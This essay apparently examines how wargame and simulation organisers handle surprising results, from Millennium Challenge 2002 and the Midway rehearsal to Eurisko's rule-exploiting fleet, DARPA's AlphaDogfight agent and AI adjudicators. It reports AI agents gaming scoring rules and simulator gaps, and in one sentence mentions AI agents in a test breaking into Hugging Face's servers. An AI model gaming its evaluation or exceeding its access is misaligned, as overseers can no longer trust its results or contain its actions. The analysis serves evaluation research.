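General Peter Pace, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the simplest defence of restoring the fleet. *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), an online essay that accepts some official explanations and rejects others, quotes him. He said that if Red killed him on the first day, he could sit idle for the next 13 days, or the organisers could revive him and get "13 more days' worth of experiment" out of him. He understated his case, because an attack on 27 July left nearly three weeks of the exercise.

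Pace gave a good reason to continue, but the extra days tested a fleet whose commanders had already seen the attack. Zenko reports that Bell's team applied the lessons and fended off Red's later attacks.

Kernan distinguished an exercise, in which units practise existing doctrine with the equipment they have, from an experiment, which tests a hypothesis about the future. He thought Van Riper had judged an experiment as though it were an exercise, and had not known about many of the practical constraints because he concentrated on Red. For instance, the C-17 transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. Kernan conceded that "an awful lot" of the criticism was valid from Van Riper's position, and said he wished he had not used the phrase "free play".

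Pace made a similar distinction at a briefing on 20 August, which CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002) transcribes. He said that an experiment changes one set of criteria at a time to see what happens, while an exercise sets one person's mind against another's. When Red's plans would have invalidated the experimental data, the organisers asked Van Riper not to carry them out. Pace "absolutely" believed that nobody had rigged the result.

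This is a fair description of an experiment, but it fits Millennium Challenge badly. To find out what one change does, organisers need a comparison run without it. Here they had one large run containing 11 concepts and 73 smaller initiatives, so even a completely free contest could not have shown which of them helped. Myers mentions 16 smaller experiments beforehand, which may have suited that purpose better.

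Kernan's deputy, Vice Admiral Martin Mayer, defended the scripting by citing the size of the event. *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* quotes him from the Army Times as saying that organisers had to script certain things or they would "never be able to bring it all together". He said Van Riper was free in some parts and constrained in others for the sake of the experiment and the live training, and he denied that anybody had cooked the books. Mayer is surely right that 13,500 people cannot wait while a simulated war takes its own course, but this justifies scripting the timing of the landing better than it justifies scripting the outcome of the fighting around it.

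Kernan also said he would have preferred to rewind. In a pure simulation, if something does not work, you can stop, turn the settings back and run it again until you have the data you need. The live forces made that impractical. Organisers who test AI agents entirely in software seldom have live forces waiting, so they usually lack this reason not to rewind.

### Did modelling errors sink the fleet?

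The defences so far accept that Red won the battle. Kernan also gave two reasons to think that the battle itself was unsound.

The first concerned the ships' positions. The real amphibious ships had to train in prescribed lanes close to the coast to avoid commercial traffic. The simulation matched its ships' positions to the real ones, which put a fleet that would normally fight from beyond the horizon within sight of the shore. Kernan said that the organisers had not foreseen this and noticed only when the ships appeared there, at about the time Red attacked. The Navy complained to him that it never fights this way.

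His second reason was that the ships could not defend themselves properly. Programmers had designed the naval model for conventional warfare on the open sea. When the organisers switched on the ships' defences in crowded waters, the ships began firing at civilian aircraft and shipping, so the organisers switched the defences off.

On this account, an artificial condition and a simulator fault together caused the disaster. Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a post on a naval affairs blog, concludes that it would have been "horrifically stupid" not to reset the exercise and that Van Riper has no basis for claiming victory.

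Van Riper reports one direct test of a modelling fault. An examination after the battle found that Blue's missiles could not shoot down enemy missiles launched from aircraft, because of limits in how the models worked together. The naval expert removed every hit by an air-launched missile from his assessment and found that Blue would have lost one ship fewer, the cruiser *Antietam*. If the original total was 19 ships lost, the corrected total was 18.

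The correction favored Blue in one respect, because it assumed that Blue would have stopped every air-launched missile. But it may also have counted too many Blue losses, because it only subtracted hits from a finished battle, and a cruiser that survives the first minute can shoot down missiles aimed at other ships. Still, the fault would have needed very large knock-on effects to account for most of the losses.

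The test also makes it less likely that all the ships' defences were off, because then there would have been little reason to single out air-launched missiles as the ones Blue could not stop. Zenko's description of an overwhelmed Aegis system also implies that the ships were trying to defend themselves. Later in the same press conference, Kernan said that the organisers had shut off "some" of the self-defence systems. Perhaps the short-range defences were off and the longer-range missiles still worked. That would reconcile the accounts, but we still would not know how many more hits the missing defences would have prevented. When a reporter asked whether cruise missiles had caused most of the losses, Kernan called it "a possibility" because of the missing defences, and said he had not yet been able to assess what happened.

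The expert left the ships where they were, so his test did not address their positions. Organisers could have moved the fleet beyond the horizon and replayed Red's attack with the same orders. That test would also have been imperfect, because Van Riper might have planned a different attack against a distant fleet. Recorded ship tracks would at least show how close to shore the fleet was. The final report on the Navy's own experiment that July and August, *Fleet Battle Experiment Juliet* by Gallup, Schacher and Jensen (2003), is an obvious place to look for them.

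Joint Forces Command's 752-page final report provides indirect evidence. Naval Gazing found no mention of the two errors as the cause of the fleet's loss, though the blog also complains that the report is short on detail. According to Zenko, the command attributed Red's initial surprise in large part to Blue's reliance on well-known and well-practised American tactics. If its analysts had found the software responsible, the command would have had a strong incentive to say so. Jones notes that it described the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful".

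*How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* summarises another explanation, from Major General Dean Cash, who directed concept development at the command. He claimed that because of anomalies in the modelling, Blue's commander knew Red was planning a pre-emptive strike but the naval staff did not. This is a weaker reason to disregard the loss, because rapid information sharing among staffs was one of the things the organisers wanted to test. They had a fault to fix if the software lost the warning, but a finding about the concept if people failed to pass it on.

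Naval Gazing also reports a less flattering account of Red's success from the naval analyst Stuart Slade. He claims that Van Riper made the attacking forces appear from nowhere, and that the small boats would probably have sunk under the weight of their missiles. The blog calls this plausible but somewhat less likely than the alternatives, and provides no document to support it. If Slade is right, Red won through a simulator fault or an exploit, and the organisers should have corrected the forces and fought the battle again.

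Some errors favoured Blue. Van Riper calculates that Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors than would have existed, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. He warns readers not to draw any conclusions from Blue's success in missile defence, and he mentions no attempt by the control cell to reverse it.

Kernan's account of the ships' positions is first-hand and specific, and a fleet further offshore would plausibly have suffered less. Nobody appears to have shown that it would have escaped serious losses. The *Antietam* result counts against the broader claim that the fleet sank because of bad software.

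### The control cell takes over Red

On 29 July, two days after the attack, the organisers began to direct Red's forces themselves. This raises a different objection from restoring Blue's fleet, which changed Blue's position but left Red with a commander who could still try to win.

Van Riper writes that the exercise director sent "commander's guidance" on operations straight to Red's chief of staff. Blue had not achieved the conditions for a landing, and the live units could not wait until it did. In messages that Van Riper reproduces, the control cell prepared for the landing by instructing Red's air-defence batteries to switch on their radars, which would expose them, and "absorb expected BLUE strikes". If the strikes did not clear a route, the cell planned to turn the batteries off in the simulation. In another message that evening, a controller reported that the staff were adjusting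 the numbers of troops at the objectives "in order to set force ratios". According to Zenko, the control cell also forbade Red to fire on the aircraft carrying the landing force.

Further interventions followed over the next eleven days:

| Date | What the organisers did | Reason, according to Van Riper |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July | Refused Red permission to use the nerve agent sarin if Blue invaded the mainland | It did not fit the Red commander's character |
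| 1 August | Refused a second request to use chemical weapons | Blue's response would require a higher security classification |
| 5 August | Told Red to script the surrender of two of the four disputed islands | Blue could not achieve favourable odds against the defenders |
| 5–9 August | Scripted the Red commander's location each day until a planned raid killed him | Blue's surveillance had failed to find him |

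Kernan and Pace gave more practical reasons for refusing the chemical attack. Kernan said that in a real war his forces would have waited for the contamination to clear or landed somewhere else, but with 36 hours of aircraft time and few training areas they could do neither. Pace told reporters that Red wanted to attack a unit that was actually on the ground, and that halting the unit would have wasted the money spent on having it there. These reasons are sensible, but they are not evidence about whether a real enemy would use sarin.

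The argument about the enemy's character does imply something about a real enemy, but it is much weaker. Van Riper says the profile he worked from clearly included a willingness to use chemical weapons against an invasion. Kernan had made the same complaint about Red's other tactics, telling Van Riper that the opposing force "would never have done what you did". If organisers can reject any move they think the enemy would not make, the exercise can only test plans against enemies they have already imagined.

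When the islands' defenders surrendered, Blue no longer had to work out how to attack all four islands, and the organisers lost a result they needed. Van Riper offers three explanations for Blue's inability to attack them all. Red's forces may have been too strong from the start, the operational net assessment may have failed to help Blue concentrate its forces, or the models may have left Red with more troops than it should have had. The second would be a failure of a concept under test, while the other two would be faults in the exercise.

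The organisers also intervened in the search for the Red commander. His staff began placing his location in the simulation on 1 August, but Blue's sensors could not find it. Rather than record the failure, the organisers scripted the information that led to the raid. This is hard to justify in an exercise meant to test whether better information helps commanders win.

Many of these interventions prevented a result instead of resetting one. The organisers barred Red from using sarin, for example, so the simulation never produced a result for a sarin attack. A later analyst can restore the ship losses to the record of the first battle, but cannot recover how a sarin attack would have turned out.

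In the rules that Van Riper reproduces, the restriction on Red initiating combat after the restart applied only to land forces during the night shift, from nine in the evening to nine in the morning, when there were too few staff to run full operations. Jones describes it more broadly, writing that Red's forces could not initiate combat although American forces could. The organisers changed the night rules on both 28 and 29 July. Joint Forces Command later acknowledged that the changes caused confusion and may have given Blue an advantage.

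The command also settled the main factual dispute. In its final report, quoted by Zenko, it acknowledged that the organisers had constrained Red's free play "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that this had "ensured a blue team operational victory". Pace had denied any rigging in August 2002, before the analysis was complete. The command's admission deserves more weight than his denial, because the command ran the exercise and had no obvious reason to concede the point unless it was true.

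### What the results were still good for

Some observations were useful despite the scripting. Kernan was enthusiastic about a communications system, costing about $500,000, that let the commander, in flight on a C-17, keep in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders. Engineers can judge whether such a link works even if the enemy is following a script, but it is harder to judge whether it would help the commander beat an enemy trying to disrupt his plans.

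Kernan was also more cautious about the four main concepts than his critics sometimes imply. He proposed only two for early adoption, and said that effects-based operations and operational net assessment needed more work. Myers wrote that American forces could not yet conduct rapid decisive operations on the desired scale, but reported that most participants thought the exercise had succeeded in determining whether those forces could do so within the decade. The scripting undermines that judgment. Van Riper thought the exercise was credible only as training that might have helped to develop some procedures.

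Zenko argues that popular accounts rely too heavily on Van Riper, who was openly sceptical of the concepts and set out to expose their weaknesses. He also blames the exercise's problems on the demands of Congress, confusion about its objectives and unclear lines of authority. He finds that the first battle had a lasting effect on some participants even though the fleet was restored. Bell called it a "eureka" moment and estimates that he later set up at least 20 red teams, groups that test a plan by thinking like an opponent.

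*Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) is more critical and calls the exercise a "poster child" for how not to design or run a wargame. Anderson served on the Red team.

People outside the exercise had to rely on a leak. Van Riper had e-mailed his concerns to colleagues, and the Army Times obtained the message. Sean Naylor's resulting story appeared the day after the exercise ended, and Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008) reproduces part of it. The U.S. Naval Institute (2002) noted in October that the details in circulation had not come from an official release. The command's final report did not become public for about a decade.

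### How far one case can be trusted

Much of this history comes from people defending their own conduct. Kernan was answering criticism of a $250 million programme he had led, a month after it ended and before his analysts had finished. Many of the quotations in Zenko's account are recollections from years later. The control cell's messages are better evidence of what the organisers did, because the cell wrote them to run the exercise, not to defend it. However, Van Riper chose which ones to reproduce.

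Van Riper's view was also incomplete. To keep the contest fair, the organisers removed his access to Blue's information and filtered Blue's true positions from Red's screens. He could easily see when the control cell overruled Red, but might never have learned of a ruling against Blue. His list therefore cannot be used to estimate how often the organisers overturned each side's successes, and the bias from selective discarding depends on those two rates.

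The case shows that organisers can have a good reason to restore a force and still leave a misleading record of how it was lost. It cannot show how common this is, or how the exercise would have turned out under other rules. No published account describes a second battle in which the fleet was beyond the horizon, its defences worked and Van Riper still commanded Red.

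## The Midway rehearsal and programs that exploited their simulators

In May 1942, while rehearsing their attack on Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific, Japanese officers reversed a ruling that two of their aircraft carriers had been lost. A month later, American aircraft sank both ships in the real battle. Writers on wargames use the story as a warning, and the U.S. Naval Institute compared it with Millennium Challenge in 2002. The original ruling was probably wrong about the weapon involved, however, which weakens the warning. In two later contests, a computer program produced the surprising result, and the organisers let it stand.

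### The dice on the *Yamato*

Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku hosted the rehearsal aboard the battleship *Yamato* from 1 to 4 May. His chief of staff, Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, ran the game and served as chief umpire. According to the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), the officer playing the Americans sent land-based bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled two dice to find the number of hits and got nine, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the hits to three, which kept the *Akagi* afloat. The *Kaga* still sank, but it reappeared in a later game about the next operation, against New Caledonia and Fiji.

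Reducing the number of hits overrode the result. Restoring the *Kaga* is easier to defend, because the officers needed a fleet to rehearse the attack on Fiji.

No record of the game's combat rules survives. If the number of hits was the total of two ordinary dice, nine or more would come up 28 per cent of the time and three or fewer only 8 per cent, so Ugaki would have replaced an ordinary result with a rarer one. The bombers could also never have scored fewer than two hits under that rule, which suggests that the problem was the rule rather than the particular roll.

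The real battle supports that suspicion. B-17 bombers from Midway found the Japanese carriers and dropped dozens of 600-pound bombs without hitting a single ship. Rob Doane, the museum's curator, explains that high-altitude bombers, unlike dive bombers and torpedo aircraft, could not hit a warship manoeuvring at speed. He therefore considers the override sound, and he is probably right about what those bombers would have achieved. But the three hits Ugaki allowed still sank a carrier, so even his corrected result was too generous to the bombers. It would have been better to change the rule for high-altitude bombing and apply the new rule to every such attack by either side.

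Doane's reason also differs from the one he attributes to Ugaki, who reportedly doubted that the Americans would be so aggressive and trusted his carriers to defend themselves if they were. The difference matters for later rulings, because an umpire who distrusts only high-altitude bombing will let a successful dive-bomber attack stand, while one who thinks the enemy is timid and the carriers are safe will overrule both kinds of attack. In June, dive bombers caught the carriers by surprise. The reason for an override can therefore do more damage than the override itself, and organisers who record only the corrected score cannot detect the problem.

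### One witness

The story comes from Fuchida Mitsuo, who commanded the *Akagi*'s air group and attended all four days of the game. He published it in 1951, in a book written with Okumiya Masatake for Japanese readers who had turned against their wartime leaders. The English edition is *Midway, the battle that doomed Japan* (1955). The museum knows of no other account that corroborates the override.

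Historians still dispute how far to trust Fuchida. He claimed that the Japanese carriers had aircraft on deck, minutes from launching, when the American dive bombers arrived, but official records showed that the aircraft were still in their hangars. He also falsely claimed to have attended the Japanese surrender aboard the USS *Missouri*. None of this shows that he invented the nine hits, but he had a motive to make Ugaki look foolish, and by 1951 everyone knew which ships had sunk.

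Later versions are more dramatic than the museum's. The U.S. Naval Institute said that umpires cancelled the loss of "several" carriers to avoid offending their superiors, whereas Fuchida complained that Ugaki overrode the umpires. In *H-006-1*, an overview of the battle from the US Naval History and Heritage Command, the officer playing the Americans does exactly what their commander, Admiral Nimitz, later did, and the umpire declares it "impossible". Rejecting a legal move that the real enemy then made would be much harder to defend than correcting a dice roll. This account is also difficult to reconcile with a raid by land-based bombers, since Nimitz's ambush depended on carriers waiting north-east of Midway. With only one known witness, the museum's more modest version seems safer.

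The museum allows that Ugaki might have taken the air threat more seriously if he had accepted the result. The Naval History and Heritage Command attributes the defeat to other mistakes. Yamamoto did not know that the American carriers were already nearby, his reconnaissance was poor, and he refused to consider that the Americans might know his plan. Accepting the nine lucky hits by bombers from Midway would not have directly corrected any of these mistakes. At most, it might have made the Japanese more cautious in general.

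Fuchida also made a broader, more serious accusation. He wrote that few participants had found time to study the plan, and that every operation from Midway to Hawaii went through without the slightest difficulty, largely because Ugaki "frequently intervened to set aside rulings made by the umpires". A single override can be correct, but if Ugaki made many, all in Japan's favour, the officers were no longer testing the plan, even if he could have defended each one. The historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, whom the museum quotes, similarly called the game "four days of scripted silliness".

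### Eurisko's fleet of rocks

Organisers who dislike a result can also accept it and change the rules for next time. The organisers of the science-fiction wargame *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron* faced that choice after 1981, when the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a fleet designed by his program Eurisko. Players in the game design fleets of spaceships and fight battles with them.

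The forum thread *Rules and Game Conventions* reproduces the abstract of an academic paper about the entry. According to the abstract, Eurisko spent June 1981 exploring designs that obeyed several hundred rules and constraints. Its fleet then won the national tournament at the Origins convention over the Fourth of July weekend. The tournament was single-elimination, with six rounds. A fleet with an even chance in every battle would win all six about once in 64 attempts, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

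The other players laughed at the fleet before losing to it, according to Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, as quoted in the mailing-list post *Professor Lenat and EURISKO’s Winning Fleet*. Drexler also quotes Lenat as saying that nobody connected with the program had played the game before, or even seen it played.

Eurisko's fleet looked strange. Of its 96 ships, 75 were identical missile ships, slow and heavily armoured, each built into an asteroid, according to a listing collins355 posted in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*.

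The best evidence of how organisers responded is Housman's *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982), a draft by Doug Housman, who ran some of the tournaments. A copy dated 4 February 1982 survives among old Stanford computer files. Housman wrote that, contrary to many expectations, the year's winners had not been wedge-shaped "Star Destroyers" but "Rocks" armed with nuclear missiles. He blamed gaps in the rules:

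- Missiles weighed nothing, and a turret reloaded forever. Housman proposed limiting each launcher to ten missiles and making ships carry the rest in magazines that took up weight.
- A ship's last remaining battery of a weapon lost strength gradually instead of being destroyed by one hit. Designers therefore bought single batteries of many weapons "not to fight with", but to absorb damage. Housman wanted turret batteries to be eliminated when hit.
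- Some ships were statistically impossible to hit. Housman proposed that certain dice rolls should always give the attacker a chance.

Eurisko's missile ships appear to have used the second gap. The code for each ship seems to show one battery of lasers and one of energy weapons beside a large number of missile batteries. That was legal, and nothing in these sources suggests that Eurisko broke a rule. It was still an exploit by Housman's standards, because he thought the rule unrealistic. Weightless missiles did contradict the game's own world, since Traveller's newer rulebook gave a missile's weight as 50 kilograms.

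Housman never mentions Eurisko in his draft, and he writes about a whole year of tournaments in which rocks had done well. The draft therefore does not show that the sponsors were trying to stop the program, though this is easy to assume from Drexler's version, in which they changed the rules after Eurisko's win. Housman also intended to use his changes only in consolation games until the organisers officially adopted them, so the draft cannot establish which rules applied at Origins in 1982.

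A hobbyist who signs himself Pete tried to reconstruct both tournaments some 35 years later and found conflicting accounts. His best guess was that no special tournament rules applied in 1981 and that some probably did in 1982. He also reported that a Eurisko fleet won again in 1982.

Eurisko's second victory could be more informative than its first. If the organisers had closed the gaps that the first fleet used, a second win would suggest that Eurisko was good at finding strong designs under whatever rules it received, and had not just found one loophole. This is a guess without knowing the rules in force and the composition of the 1982 fleet.

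The draft also shows how easily a repair can introduce new problems. Housman calculated that forty 50-kilogram missiles make a metric ton, when the correct number is twenty. He proposed letting fast ships slip behind the enemy's lines and concentrate their fire on two ships, which would be the only ones able to fire back. One commenter, BE, immediately saw that a player could hide a huge warship between two small fighters. Another, THS, warned that a new rule for the largest guns would cause disputes. Housman tested his changes in consolation games and reported that players liked them and designed more varied fleets. This was a sensible check, because a game in which many kinds of fleet can win probably has fewer dominant loopholes. Organisers who repair a simulator and recompute the old result without playing again would miss any loopholes the repair introduced.

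### Head-on attacks in AlphaDogfight

An implausible win matters more in simulated air combat than in simulated spaceship combat, because air combat also happens in reality. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, the US military research agency DARPA had eight teams build AI agents to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in one-on-one gun battles. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulation, ran the contests and described the August 2020 finals in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022). In the finals, an agent from a small company, Heron Systems, beat Lockheed Martin's agent by 16 kills to 4. It then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger.

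Heron's agent usually turned straight towards its opponent, fired as the two aircraft closed, and veered away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that it sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Against other programs it scored 213 kills and died 16 times. In training, US pilots normally have to stay at least 500 feet apart and may not attack each other head-on, partly to prevent accidents and partly because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the wreckage.

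The trials had no such restriction, so Heron's agent broke no rule of the contest. The scoring encouraged what it did. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built the Lockheed agent, explain that the simulator did not model individual shots. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone, two degrees wide, extending from its nose. At a distance of *d* feet, the rate was:

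damage per second = (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500, for distances between 500 and 3,000 feet

Outside that range, it was zero. Damage therefore built up twice as fast at 500 feet as at 1,750, which rewarded flying close. An aircraft lost if it took too much damage or dropped below 1,000 feet. Pope and colleagues list no penalty for a near miss. The fight ended as soon as either aircraft's health reached zero, so the winner never had to fly through the debris. Closing from 500 feet to 100 did not let Heron's agent inflict any further damage, but it apparently did the agent no harm either.

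Lockheed's agent also learned head-on attacks. It switched between three policies, which are trained rules for choosing actions. The designers rewarded one for getting behind its opponent, as human pilots try to do, and the other two for pointing at the opponent and scoring hits from any angle. Those two learned to attack from every side. The agent won all five fights in its own match against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. Since two teams arrived at similar tactics, the scoring probably explains them, rather than something peculiar to Heron's training.

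The organisers kept the result, and DARPA (2020) announced that Heron's agent had beaten the pilot in five straight dogfights. DARPA's programme manager, Dan Javorsek, was more cautious. According to Verdict, he told reporters that the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artefact" that nobody had considered, and that he had seen some peculiar behaviour in the fights. The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) also quotes him as saying that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed". DARPA planned to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base so that other pilots could try to beat the agents, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020).

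More pilots would have helped. Even if the five fights had been independent, five wins would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true win rate as low as 55 per cent. They were not quite independent, because Banger had watched the earlier rounds and was adapting. In the last fight he used aggressive manoeuvres to survive the opening passes and lasted longer, but he still lost. So few fights are weak evidence for DeMay and colleagues' conclusion that AI agents could surpass human experts, and they acknowledge that the agents had unrealistic advantages such as perfect information.

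### Which part of the win was real?

Heron's agent won through a combination of methods, some of which would work outside the simulator, so calling its win an exploit would be too simple.

A willingness to risk collision might carry over to real combat, because an uncrewed aircraft has no pilot to lose and commanders might accept losing it to destroy a more valuable one. Banger observed that the agent was not limited by the doctrine that pilots learn. To that extent, the head-on attack is a legal move, though an unexpected one, and an umpire who disallowed it because no pilot would fly that way would repeat the mistake attributed to Ugaki.

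The agent's aim is more doubtful. DARPA's commentator Justin Mock called it "superhuman", but the simulator supplied each aircraft's position and movement without sensor errors. Banger's headset was meant to show him the same information, but he had to read it, while the program could use exact numbers. A real aircraft has to estimate where its opponent is, and small errors matter when the target must stay inside a two-degree cone. The missing debris was plainly a feature of the simulator, and no real aircraft could rely on it.

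Organisers could separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time. They could add sensor errors, then continue the simulation after a kill so that debris can destroy the winner, and run a few hundred fights under each condition. They should also let the teams retrain their agents, since an agent trained without debris has had no reason to learn to avoid it. If Heron's agent kept winning, its success would be stronger evidence about air combat. If it started losing, the organisers would know which assumption the original victory depended on. None of the accounts of the finals describes such a comparison.

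The follow-on programme moved towards real aircraft and, according to Pope and colleagues, culminated in a live exercise with full-sized ones. Flying exposes agents to real sensors and aerodynamics. But flight tests cannot answer every question about the head-on attack if the organisers keep aircraft 500 feet apart for safety, as they reasonably might.

Even repeating a run exactly can be difficult. Pope and colleagues found that the same agent, in the same starting position, could win on one type of graphics processor and lose on another. The outputs differed by about one part in a million, but the agent acted 50 times a second and the differences accumulated. They dealt with this by cutting off the later decimal places. If organisers replay a suspicious win on a different machine and the agent loses, rounding may be the only cause.

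### Evidence about the world and evidence about the agent

A win that depends on an exploit is poor evidence about the simulated world but good evidence about the agent. Eurisko's fleet doesn't help predict how heavy missiles would affect a battle, because its missiles weighed nothing. But its success showed that the program could search several hundred rules and find a combination that experienced players had laughed at. Heron's 213 kills are a poor estimate of how often the agent would survive a real gun battle, but they show how it behaves when there is no scoring penalty for coming within 100 feet of another aircraft. This is useful to anyone considering giving the agent another task with different imperfect rules.

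If the laboratory had discarded every head-on kill, the remaining fights might have shown more accurately how well the agents performed conventional manoeuvres, but they would have been a worse guide to what the agents would do if left alone. Overriding the kills during a fight would have been worse still, because the agent would then have continued from a position its own choices had not produced.

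The exploits are also limited evidence about the agents, because neither program disobeyed an instruction. Eurisko had the rules but apparently no description of the fleets the designers hoped to see, and agents trained on a score get no signal that a high-scoring move is unwelcome. Their exploits show that they can find gaps and tend to use them when nothing discourages it. To learn whether an agent would exploit a gap against instructions, evaluators have to state the restriction and see whether the agent follows it, as some do when they look for cheating in current task suites.

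These cases cannot show how often organisers are right to reject a result. People remember Ugaki's override because the *Akagi* and the *Kaga* sank a month later. If the Japanese had won at Midway, Fuchida would have had little reason to describe it. He recalled frequent interventions in the *Yamato* game, but only the one about the carriers is well known. Similarly, the programs became famous because they won, and entries that searched for loopholes but lost in the first round attract much less attention. Estimating the rate would require a log of every intervention in a long series of games and an independent check of each ruling.

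## Controlled replays: the same moves and dice, ruled on again

No known study runs the same AI contest with and without resets. The closest evidence comes from researchers who keep part of a contest fixed and repeat the rest. Epstein took moves that players had already made, kept the original dice rolls, and had different adjudicators rule on them again. He found no earlier study that compared adjudication methods in this way, or that checked each AI judge against its own repeat rulings under each method. His experiment shows how often a second ruling differs from the first, which matters to anyone thinking of overriding a ruling.

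### Nine games with fixed dice

Epstein used a published exercise from the Long Game Project, a consultancy he founded that designs wargames and other exercises. The exercise is about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents taking an OpenAI test broke into the servers of the company Hugging Face. Players in seven roles, including the laboratory, a regulator and outside investigators, submit actions over six turns, each representing a month. There were nine games with 42 actions each, for a total of 378. The players followed scripts, so they never reacted to a ruling.

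For each action, the player states the odds of success and lists arguments for and against. The adjudicator turns these into a difficulty and a modifier. The action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die, plus the modifier, reaches the difficulty. The rulebook uses a formula:

difficulty = (100 − stated percentage) / 5 + 1

The result is rounded and kept between 1 and 20. The modifier is the number of arguments for the action minus the number against, up to three either way, plus any adjustment for resources.

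Epstein compared the rulebook with two AI judges, Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A semi-rigid judge started from the rulebook's numbers, while a free judge set the difficulty itself and treated the player's odds as just another claim. He also added DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6 to form a panel of four. Each member ruled as a free judge, and the panel used the median of their implied odds.

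In Epstein's example, a player gives an action a 60 per cent chance and the die shows 10. The rulebook sets the difficulty at 9 and adds 2 to the roll, so the action succeeds with a total of 12. Gemini, ruling freely on the same action, sets the difficulty at 12 and adds nothing, so the action fails.

Under the rulebook, a roll of 7 or more would have succeeded, a 70 per cent chance. Gemini required 12 or more, a 45 per cent chance. The outcomes therefore differ only on rolls from 7 to 11, a quarter of all rolls. Epstein counts changed outcomes, so his figures understate how often adjudicators disagreed about the odds.

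The rulebook always produces the same ruling, but it relies on the player's claims. A player who claims 80 per cent instead of 60 lowers the difficulty from 9 to 5, and three arguments for the action with none against raise the odds from 80 to 95 per cent. An AI agent trained to win could learn to exaggerate both the percentage and the arguments. Epstein acknowledges that rigid adjudication in professional wargames uses data independent of the player's claim.

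### How often a judge disagrees with itself

Epstein had both judges rule on all the actions again, with the same dice. He uses "noise floor" to mean the share of outcomes that changed.

| What changed between the two rulings | Outcomes changed, semi-rigid | Outcomes changed, free |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: Opus 5 ruled again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Nothing: Gemini 3.1 Pro ruled again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
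| Gemini replaced Opus 5 | 7.7% | 17.5% |

This direction is expected, because a judge that starts from a rulebook number should vary less than one that doesn't. But under the semi-rigid method, Opus 5 changed fewer outcomes than Gemini when it ruled again, even though it kept the rulebook's difficulty in only 16.4 per cent of its rulings, compared with 92.9 per cent for Gemini.

Replacing one AI judge with another had surprisingly little effect. Even two equivalent judges would disagree about as often as each disagrees with itself, and Epstein found that the replacement changed about three percentage points more outcomes than that under either method. Nine games are too few to confirm the difference.

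Noise also explains much of the apparent disagreement between free judges and the rulebook. When Opus 5 ruled freely, it departed from the rulebook on 12.4 per cent of outcomes. Epstein estimates that noise alone would produce departures on 7.9 per cent, so an organiser who treated every departure as a considered judgement would be wrong about more than half of them.

The overall success rate hardly reflects these changes. The rulebook passed 271 of the 378 actions and the panel passed 279, a difference of only 8, although the panel changed 40 outcomes. It must have turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures.

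A few changed rulings can still matter a great deal. The published exercise reported that in six of the nine games, the next generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work. This finding depended on only 15 rulings. Under the panel it occurred in all nine games, and the count changed every time a judge ruled again:

| Judge and method | First run | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, semi-rigid | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
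| Gemini, semi-rigid | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Opus 5, free | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Gemini, free | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

By contrast, the finding that the players adopted a condition on releasing future agents depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games on every adjudicator's first run, and only one repeat lowered the count, to eight. Epstein suggests counting the rulings behind a conclusion before arguing about the quality of the judge. This is sensible advice, but he offers it as a hypothesis based on four findings, and the number of rulings doesn't fully explain how stable a finding is. Another finding depended on 11 rulings, and its count changed in only one of the four repeats.

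### What the experiment leaves out

Epstein kept the moves fixed so that he could attribute a changed outcome to the adjudicator. If a judge reverses a ruling in turn two of a live game, the players face a different situation and choose different moves. By turn five, nobody can separate the effect of the judge's later rulings from the effect of the players' reactions to the first one. The judges' inputs still varied in his replays, but only in that each judge saw its own earlier rulings in the same game.

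This design gives a noise floor for rulings but not for who wins. In the invented carrier battle, one changed ruling in turn three determines whether Blue has a fleet for the rest of the game, but players might adapt and reach much the same result anyway. Epstein recalculated the published findings by adding up the effects of the new rulings, which gives only a first approximation of what live players would have done.

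The exercise also has no correct answers, so the experiment measures stability but not accuracy. For example, a rulebook that allows boats to travel at 400 knots will give the same unrealistic result every time. Epstein plans to have two human wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the AI rulings, but has not yet done so.

All nine games share one scenario and repeat much of the same text. Epstein ran the repeats six weeks after the first rulings, so updates to the AI services may have caused some of the changes. His preprint has not been peer reviewed, he tested his own organisation's engine, and he discloses that his firm could profit if these methods spread. He also discloses that Anthropic's Claude wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the text under his direction. Opus 5, one of the two main judges, is a Claude model. The exact percentages need independent replication before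 anyone relies on them, but the gap between the two methods was large for both judges and no game reversed it.

### Sending back only the unwelcome rulings

If organisers doubt a free AI judge's ruling and ask it to rule again, a different answer may be noise rather than a correction. Epstein's judges changed roughly one outcome in seven without any new information. Applying this result to resets is an inference, because Epstein repeated every ruling and did not study resets.

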